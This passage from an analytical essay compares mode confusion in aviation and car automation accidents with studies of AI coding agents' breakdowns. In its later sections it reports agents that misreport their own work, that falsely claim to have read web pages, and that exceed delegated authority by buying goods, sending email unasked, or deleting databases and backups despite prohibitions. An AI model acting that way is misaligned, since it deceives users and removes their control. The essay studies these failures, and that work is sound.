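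The Ethiopian crew's position was different, because Boeing had by then sent airlines a bulletin about the symptoms and a later message that named MCAS. The voice recorder recorded the first officer saying "stab trim cut-out", the name of the switches that turn off the motor that moves the tail, and the captain agreeing. They had therefore traced the problem at least as far as the tail. But the aircraft was flying so fast that they couldn't move the tail by hand. The data recorder shows two short electric commands to raise the nose near the end of the flight, followed by an automatic command to lower it, so somebody had presumably turned the motor back on. The crew may not have expected MCAS to return, or they may have expected it but seen no other way to raise the nose.

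American investigators later objected that the Ethiopian final report paid too little attention to the crew's performance. Both sides accepted that MCAS had pushed the nose down. They could disagree about the crew partly because the recordings were open to more than one interpretation.

### San Antonio: a driver who survived

Investigators can ask a surviving driver what happened, but the answers may leave much unresolved. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, examined two 2024 crashes in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). Both involved BlueCruise, a Ford driver-assistance system that steers the car and controls its speed. It can let drivers take their hands off the wheel, but they must keep watching the road. The NTSB found that alcohol had impaired the driver in the second crash, in Philadelphia, so the first,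 in San Antonio, is a better case for studying what a driver understood.

On the night of 24 February 2024, a Ford travelling at almost 75 miles per hour hit a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane of a motorway. The Honda's driver died. The NTSB found no sign that either the Ford or its driver had braked or steered before the impact. A camera in the Ford monitored where the driver was looking, and the system had prompted the driver to look at the road 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash.

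The driver told the police that BlueCruise was on, and said of the Honda, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." According to Ford's notes from a conversation about two weeks later, the driver said they didn't remember any alerts and had been "definitely paying attention to the road", but might have glanced at the centre screen, which was showing the way to a charging station. The driver declined an interview with the NTSB.

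The NTSB concluded that the screen distracted the driver and that the driver relied too much on the automation. The evidence for distraction is good. It avoids the circularity that Dekker and Hollnagel object to in explanations such as "complacency", because the car recorded the driver's glances away from the road before anything had gone wrong. "Overreliance" is harder to establish if it means the driver expected the car to stop for an obstacle. The driver may have believed this, or may have known the car might not stop and thought a quick look was safe. People also look at screens for too long in cars with no automation.

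The driver may have sincerely believed they were paying attention. Ford's system reset its timer after even a brief glance at the road, so a driver could keep resetting it by looking up now and then, and still feel attentive.

Failing to remember something is also weak evidence that it didn't happen. Another driver, who had swerved around the Honda moments earlier, didn't recall seeing any lights on it, and the Ford's driver didn't recall any taillights. But a laboratory examination for the NTSB found a stretched filament in one of the Honda's bulbs, which showed that a brake or parking light had been on at impact. The Ford's driver could have missed or forgotten the alerts in the same way.

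### Hindsight

It is easy for someone who knows how these journeys ended to pick out the clue that should have revealed the problem, such as the amber needle near Strasbourg. Dekker distinguishes between data that were available, meaning physically present in the cockpit, and data that were observable to the crew given their display, tasks and knowledge. An investigator can prove that the needle was amber, but that doesn't show that the pilots, who were trying to line up with the runway, could have noticed it and understood what it meant.

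For the same reason, Dekker considers statements about what a crew should have done useless for explaining what they did. The crew didn't know there would be an accident. Dekker instead tries to reconstruct the situation in the order the crew met it, and asks why their actions made sense to them at the time.

This is a good corrective, but it has its own bias. An investigator who assumes every action made sense will usually find a reason for it, but the crew may never have had that reason. The supposed plan to isolate the left altimeter could be an example. Dekker accepts that the data "always underdetermine" such explanations and aims only for the most plausible account.

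One way to test an account would be to give other 737 pilots the same information up to a certain moment, without telling them the outcome, and ask what they think is happening. If most of them believed that the right autopilot protected them, Dekker's account would be much stronger, but the three pilots at Schiphol might still have been exceptions.

The purpose of an official investigation also affects what goes into the report. The French commission chose its final explanations partly by how probable they were and partly by whether they raised important safety issues. It kept the faulty control panel on the list because of the safety issues it raised. This makes sense for preventing accidents, because an airline can guard against several possible causes at once. But it means the list is not a neutral summary of the evidence about what the captain believed.

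### The crews who didn't crash

Accident investigations start from a bad outcome and work back to a belief. To judge how dangerous the belief is, we need to go the other way:

$$P(\text{crash} \mid \text{belief}) = \frac{P(\text{belief} \mid \text{crash})\,P(\text{crash})}{P(\text{belief})}.$$

An investigation can help estimate the first term on the right, the chance that a crew who crashed held the belief. It provides almost no information about the denominator, how common the belief is among all crews. If the belief is rare, it may be very dangerous. If half of all crews hold it and nearly all of them land safely, something else must explain why some crashed.

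The French investigators looked for other cases and found at least two earlier incidents, in different countries, in which A320 crews had confused the two descent modes. Neither the manufacturer nor the certification authorities had known about them. One airline had already banned angle mode because it didn't want to pay for the extra training.

Airlines had flown the A320 for about 1.4 million hours by the end of 1992. At the commission's rate of one unnoticed error per 100,000 hours, that would mean roughly 14 such errors for one crash. The true number may well be higher, because the rate comes from reported incidents and some crews hadn't thought theirs worth reporting.

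Luck and equipment account for part of the difference. In some of the harmless cases, the crew discovered the mistake only when they saw the ground or when an alarm warned them that they were too close to it. The aircraft that crashed near Strasbourg had no such alarm, and it was flying toward a mountain. If a captain had held the same mistaken belief over a plain in clear weather, it would probably not appear in any accident report.

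The Schiphol accident has a similar history. The Dutch investigators found that the same altimeter fault had appeared twice in the aircraft's previous eight landings, and both flights had ended safely. Those crews had presumably learned from the same manuals. It would be very useful to know what they thought was happening, but people rarely ask crews about this after a safe landing.

Accidents still provide evidence that other methods would probably miss. Before the A320 entered service, test crews flew 50 real flights and 20 simulator flights to show that two pilots could manage it. Observers noted 97 errors, but according to the commission, none was a misunderstanding of the flight modes attributable to the cockpit's design. But seventy flights are far too few to catch a mistake that goes unnoticed once in 100,000 hours, and test pilots aren't typical users.

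The best remedy would be to study ordinary flights in the same detail as accidents. The commission found one airline that came close. A computer searched the recordings of its flights for anything unusual, and specialists investigated what it found, asking the crew if necessary. Of the sources the investigators consulted, they thought only this one could reliably provide enough detail about such incidents. But the programme depended on a delicate agreement within the company, so the airline did not share the results. Pilots elsewhere in France had little reason to volunteer such information, because the rules did not protect them from punishment for mistakes that nobody else had noticed.

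## Session logs and incident reports from AI coding agents

The airline that searched its own flight recordings kept the results private, but many software developers now publish comparable records of their ordinary work with coding agents. These agents are language models that can read and edit files and run commands. A developer types a request, the agent works on it alone, occasionally for almost an hour, and the developer replies. The software can save every request, action and complaint.

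A developer has to give a coding agent instructions in words, and often has to write again if the agent does something else. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) contains almost 18,000 sessions from developers who agreed to publish them, with more than 229,000 requests and 2 million agent actions. The records also show which lines of the final code the agent wrote and which the developer wrote. These developers are early adopters, so they may not be typical.

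### Finding conflicts through objections

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 sessions, about 28% of them from an earlier release of the same collection. They found 16,118 episodes in which a breakdown became visible because the developer corrected the agent or objected.

Agents misread what the developer wanted in 26.95% of the episodes. Of these misreadings, 44.10% involved a request that left out something important. Agents broke an explicit instruction in 38.33% of episodes and misreported their own work in 22.58%. The figures overlap because an episode could have several labels.

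In a smaller group, 11.56%, the disagreement was about the state of the project, which makes these cases closer to the tank example. In one case, a developer pasted in errors that named particular files. The agent replied that those files did not exist in the project and blamed outdated settings. The developer ran the program again and got the same errors. The developer and the agent explained the same error message differently, whereas in a misreading of intent they interpret the developer's request differently.

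A developer working on a page of popular memes asked an agent, "could we paginate?" The agent agreed and added infinite scroll, which loads more items as the user moves down the page. When the developer asked how to get to the next page, the agent answered that the page already had "infinite scroll pagination". The developer had apparently meant separate pages with a way to move between them, while the agent took "paginate" to include any way of showing a long list in parts.

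Tang and colleagues classify this as a misreading of an underspecified request, which is the most natural explanation. But the developer may have had no particular design in mind and looked for a "next" button only because the agent had called the result pagination. In that case, the agent would not have misread the request, and the developer would have had a false belief about the finished page. Asking the developer "What did you expect to see?" might have shown which explanation was right, but a researcher reading the log months later can't ask.

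### How a language model read 20,000 sessions

Tang and colleagues used the language model GPT-5.4 to find and label the breakdowns. It read each session as a whole, because an objection may make sense only in light of an instruction several messages earlier. For each breakdown, it wrote a short record with exact quotations. It then reviewed the records, discarded those that the quotations didn't support, and labelled the rest by form, cause, damage and outcome.

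The check discarded 46% of the 29,896 records. In about two-fifths of these, the model had mostly flagged things the developer hadn't seemed to mind, such as an extra change by the agent. It had assumed what the developer wanted, which is much the same mistake as the agents in the logs had made. In the other discarded records, the model had relied on information missing from the log, such as whether the agent had carried out a task outside the recorded chat.

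Two experts read 200 of the remaining records and judged 93% of them to be genuine. Two researchers independently labelled 100 records and agreed on the form of the breakdown in 79% of them, but on the causes in only 65%. The causes the model assigned matched the researchers' final answers 72% of the time. The model could not determine a cause from the log for 26.85% of all episodes.

The 26.95% figure for misread intent is more reliable than the 44.10% figure for underspecified requests. Two experts can agree that a developer who asked "could we paginate?" wanted page buttons, but still disagree about whether the request was too vague or the agent should have understood it.

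Neither number measures how often agents misread requests, because the analysis includes only breakdowns. The number of objections also depends heavily on the definition. Baumann and colleagues counted pushback in 45.7% of user turns. Tang and colleagues found about one episode per 20 user turns in command-line sessions, most of them from the earlier release of Baumann's collection. One episode can include several objections. Baumann and colleagues also counted failure reports, and a developer who pastes in an error message may just be continuing to debug.

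### Conflicts that nobody voiced

Tang and colleagues exclude conflicts that the developer never voiced. If a developer rejects the agent's code without comment or repairs it by hand, it doesn't count as an episode. This affects the mix of episodes as well as their number. Let $a_i$ be the true number of conflicts of type $i$, and $v_i$ the share of them that developers voice. The share of type $i$ in the logs is then

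$$\frac{a_i v_i}{\sum_j a_j v_j}.$$

Suppose agents misread 100 requests and write 100 small bugs. If developers object to 80 of the misreadings but only 40 of the bugs, misreadings make up two-thirds of the logged episodes but only half of all episodes. Tang and colleagues expect this kind of distortion because developers tend to complain when an agent breaks an explicit rule but often fix small bugs themselves.

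The same problem makes trends hard to interpret. The number of episodes per user turn fell between February 2025 and April 2026. Agents probably improved, but developers may also have checked less of the agents' work. In 41% of the sessions that Baumann and colleagues studied, the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that the developer saved. Developers kept 65.0% of the agent's code in these sessions, compared with 55.9% when they shared the writing with the agent. Baumann and colleagues note that this could reflect better code or less scrutiny. Code from these sessions also introduced about 3.8 times as many security weaknesses per line as code that people wrote themselves, so some developers probably accepted code that did not do what they thought.

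Some of the silent conflicts may show up in discarded code. Developers saved only 59.4% of the code that agents produced, and they chose not to keep most of the rest. But a developer might delete code because the agent misunderstood the request, or because they asked for two versions and preferred the other one.

Researchers can also look for dissatisfaction in what people write next. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) used 107 conversations in which people had marked the ChatGPT answers that dissatisfied them. Of the 824 messages from users, 17.8% followed such an answer. The best of several programs tested scored 33.2% at identifying these messages, on a measure where random guessing would score about 17.8% and a perfect program 100%.

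One dissatisfied user wrote only "SHORTER", which is easier to recognise as a complaint when read with the user's previous request. The sample was small, and better programs might detect more dissatisfaction. Still, if users' replies often give so little sign of it, a collection of objections will probably miss many conflicts.

A more direct method is to ask developers what their program does and compare their answers with the code, as in *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia*, a 2026 study of an experimental programming tool. One participant wrote that "unrelated users can see nothing", but the program did not check who was requesting a PDF, so strangers could open it. Because the participant did not know this, a session log would have shown no objection. Participants described their code more accurately when they had used Aporia. However, one participant thought of a gap only while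 filling in the researchers' form, which supports Rouse and Morris's suspicion that measuring a mental model changes it.

A chat log can also make a developer appear more careful than they are. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), ten experienced developers used GitHub Copilot on an unfamiliar web application. The types of developer who most often asked Copilot to check its work spent the least time testing that work themselves. Ten people are too few to establish a pattern, but the result is a good reason to record what developers do outside the chat.

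### Settings that cover less than they seem to

Session logs record what a developer asked for, but often not which limits they thought the agent was working under. People sometimes explain those assumptions when they report a problem. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026) studied public reports about Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. Yan screened 106 of 1,161 candidates and reconstructed 30 episodes, comparing the limit each person had relied on with what the software enforced.

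| What went wrong | Episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The control worked as built, but the user couldn't see what it covered | 17 | Safety rules in a subfolder did not apply when the agent edited files with shell commands |
| The user treated a written instruction as an enforced rule | 5 | A user asked the agent to delete only old notes and show them first, but it deleted thousands of current ones |
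| The user didn't know about a capability | 5 | A user's sign-in email address appeared in ten saved versions of a project |
| A control that the user understood correctly failed | 3 | Gemini CLI listed 14 prohibitions as active, but the agent twice deleted a branch, a separate line of work in a project |

In the subfolder case, Claude Code loaded the safety rules only when it opened a file with one particular tool. It had also received an instruction to prefer shell commands, which bypassed that tool. One command corrupted a file, and the damage reached the backups before the user noticed it days later. If asked beforehand whether they had safety rules, the user would have correctly said yes, so the question would not have revealed their false belief about which actions the rules covered.

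Another user turned on a "demo mode" for screen sharing, which silently disabled their project permissions for three days, while the product's diagnostic reported no problem. This closely resembles the tank's hold mode, except that the tank had a small label, which the operator missed. The opposite happened to Codex users who had chosen full access and told the agent never to ask for approval. A hidden setting overrode the visible one, so the agent still couldn't make deletions they had authorised.

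The case of the deleted notes is harder to classify. The user expected to see a list before the agent deleted anything, but a commenter pointed out that the instruction had no punctuation and could be read differently. Yan treats the case as both an ambiguous instruction and a missing confirmation step. The user may have misjudged how strictly the agent would follow instructions, and the agent may have misunderstood what the user meant.

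In the Gemini branch case, by contrast, the user understood what the prohibitions were for and had checked that they were active. Another contributor reproduced the failure. The software was at fault, so more training would not have helped this user.

None of the 30 reports described noticing a problem before the action began. Nine people noticed during the action, five afterwards but before it had further effects, and 16 only after damage had occurred. However, a user who spotted the problem in time and stopped the agent was unlikely to appear in the sample, because Yan included only episodes with real consequences and people are more likely to write a report after losing files.

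Yan labelled all the cases alone and did not carry out a planned consistency check. An AI assistant proposed some of the labels. The selection favoured well-documented cases, several of which came from the same technical fault, and new kinds of fault were still appearing when Yan stopped reading. The counts of 17 for hidden scope and 3 for a broken control therefore don't show that hidden scope is about six times as common, but the cases illustrate that it can arise in many ways, even among people experienced enough to send detailed reports.

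The users also described their expectations after they knew what had gone wrong, and people who want a company to fix a fault have a reason to make their original expectations sound clear. Yan used one report, which an agent had written, as evidence of the technical fault but not of the person's reasoning.

### Asking for things the assistant cannot do

Users can also assume that an assistant has abilities it lacks. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2025) looked for this in conversations from 2023 and 2024. The assistant ran on older models, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and couldn't browse the web, run programs or remember earlier sessions. When a user asked it to read a web page, the researchers knew that the request assumed an ability it didn't have.

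The researchers used language models to screen 11,429 conversations about the programming language Python, then read the 754 that seemed most relevant. They found at least one of eight possible misconceptions in 450 of them. The most common concerned access to the internet and appeared in 221 conversations. Users treated the assistant as a calculator in 85, asked it to run code in 84, and asked for pictures or other non-text output in 62.

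O'Brien and colleagues call these potential misconceptions because a user may be testing the assistant. During a chess-like game, one user asked for numbers from a random function, then questioned whether the assistant had really called such a function. The assistant eventually described the numbers as "purely hypothetical examples". The opening request seemed to reflect a mistaken belief, but the later questions suggest the user had doubts.

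An earlier version of the study tried to cover more kinds of belief. For example, the researchers couldn't agree on whether people who asked if their code "works" thought the assistant could run it. Agreement between annotators was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers then refined the definitions and kept only eight kinds of belief with clear examples. Agreement reached 0.72 after discussion, partly because they had dropped the beliefs that were hardest to infer.

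The assistant often did little to correct the user. Only 30.7% of the 450 conversations contained an explicit refusal, such as "I cannot". The rate was 62.9% for requests for pictures and other non-text output, but 25.3% for requests that needed the internet. In some of the conversations without an explicit refusal, the assistant claimed to have read a page it could not open. An invented summary may contain nothing that looks wrong, unlike the writing assistant's suggestions in which Rismani and colleagues planted spelling mistakes.

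Some misconceptions may have lasted longer partly because the failures they caused were harder to notice. Of the users who made requests that assumed internet access, 18% did so in more than one conversation, while none of those who asked for non-text output did. A missing picture is an obvious failure, but a plausible summary of a web page gives the user no reason to doubt that the assistant can read web pages. However, O'Brien and colleagues identified users by their internet addresses, which is imprecise, and users whose requests visibly failed may have stopped using the assistant.

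### Actions that the user had not approved

News reports of AI incidents cover a wider range of users. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 incidents selected from two public databases into 12 kinds of failure. In the largest group, with 261 incidents, an agent went beyond what the user understood they had delegated. For instance, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31.

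The journalist could explain that they had wanted information, but most incident records contain much less about the user. The two databases don't record how independently the agent was working, how many actions it took after the last human input, or whether anyone could undo the result. Wang and colleagues based their categories on what the reports described and did not infer anyone's mental state. This probably helped two coders agree well on the categories, but it means the counts can't show what users believed. The databases also tend to include severe cases and miss failures that companies caught internally.

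In 60 incidents, the failure was visible but nobody had a meaningful chance to stop it, and 54 of these involved highly autonomous agents. One coding agent deleted a company's main database and its backups in about nine seconds. Even a user who understood the agent's settings perfectly might have been too slow to stop it.

A controlled study can record the user's reaction before the event becomes a news story. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science students use an agent called OpenClaw for five everyday tasks. In one, the agent wrote and sent an email to a professor. After each task, the students gave ratings from 1 to 5:

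| Task | Success | Trust | Understood beforehand what it would do | Wanted it to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 4.00 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email | 3.70 | 3.10 | 3.20 | 4.65 |
| Compare internships | 4.70 | 3.95 | 3.50 | 2.50 |
| Plan a schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 3.75 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment | 4.80 | 3.80 | 3.70 | 2.40 |

All 20 students brought up that the agent had sent the email without asking. One admitted telling it to send the message but had still expected a chance to review it. The student apparently meant "send it once I have looked at it", while the agent took the instruction as permission to send immediately. Checking whether the agent had followed the instruction would not reveal this disagreement.

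Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret". The user accepts that the agent did the job competently but regrets that it acted without approval. The researchers distinguish this regret from automation surprise, which they describe as the user's confusion about what the system did.

The separation is useful, but the ratings only partly support it. The email task had the lowest average for understanding beforehand what the agent would do, although the differences between tasks weren't statistically significant. It also had the lowest average for success, so some students may have been surprised, or unhappy with the email itself. In the scheduling task, eight students were surprised that the agent had written a file, which is an ordinary automation surprise.

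There is strong evidence that students wanted more control over the email, since they wanted the agent to ask first significantly more than in any other task. The reason is less certain, because sending an email can't be undone and another person sees it, and the study didn't vary these two features separately. The researchers also asked what was most confusing or risky about each task, which invited students to mention the missing preview.

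### How far the comparison with cockpit modes goes

An agent's settings closely resemble cockpit modes. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes some products with one switch for everything the agent does, and others with separate limits for each tool, folder or project. A user can misread the active setting or misunderstand what it covers, as a pilot can with VNAV ALT. Researchers could study these errors with existing methods, such as asking users what a setting covers or searching a model of the permission rules for surprising cases.

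A setting is only one of the things that users rely on. Suppose a developer expects the agent to ask before it deletes a file. The expectation might come from any of these:

| What the developer relies on | Why the agent might ask first | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| A setting | The software blocks deletion without approval | The setting doesn't cover some commands |
| A written instruction | The model reads the instruction and follows it | The model overlooks it or reads it differently |
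| A habit | The agent has always asked before | Nothing requires it to ask again |

In ordinary sessions, the agent asks for approval and the developer answers under all three mechanisms, so the developer can't tell from this behaviour which mechanism is producing it. Twenty sessions without an unapproved deletion would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14% per session, assuming the sessions are independent.

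Yan found that people combined such signals into one boundary and almost never said which signals the software would enforce. Wang and colleagues describe a typed prohibition as a request that the agent weighs against other requests, rather than a boundary it can't cross. They cite the case of a company founder who repeatedly told Replit's coding agent to make no changes, but the agent then deleted the company's database.

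The comparison with cockpits starts to fail here because there may be no rule that determines whether a language model will follow a particular instruction next time. An engineer can look up what the tank's controller does in hold, so an operator's belief about hold is either right or wrong. With an agent, the most accurate belief may be "It will probably ask first", and one successful check can't confirm that it always will. Someone who is certain that the agent will ask could be overconfident even if it does ask.

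A coding agent also has to guess what the user means all the time, which an autopilot does not do in the same way. The autopilot near Strasbourg didn't consider whether the captain might have meant an angle. In one episode from Tang and colleagues, a developer asked why a slide was "showing landscape". The agent took the question as a complaint and changed the shape of the slides, but the developer wanted the whole presentation in widescreen landscape. Even if the developer had known every setting, they could have prevented this only by wording the question differently.

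A researcher therefore has to examine both what the user expects the agent to do and what the agent thinks the user wants. The agent's belief is also hard to test. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) notes that users rarely list what is off-limits, so the agent has to infer it. If researchers write the limits into the request to get a clear right answer, the agent can follow the text instead of inferring them.

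An agent's reports about itself are also less reliable than a mode label. In another episode, a developer asked an agent to confirm that a feature was complete. The agent said all ten tasks were in place, but the developer immediately got an error because the database lacked a column. The mode label "RETARD" misled the crew near Schiphol, but an engineer could trace it to a rule, whereas an agent's message comes from the same language model that did the work and may have no such rule behind it.

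Researchers may have to infer the agent's interpretation of a request as well as the person's. The collection from Baumann and colleagues includes the reasoning that agents wrote in more than 6,600 sessions, which can contain the agent's explanation of a request. But the model generated that explanation too, and it may leave out whatever led the agent to act.
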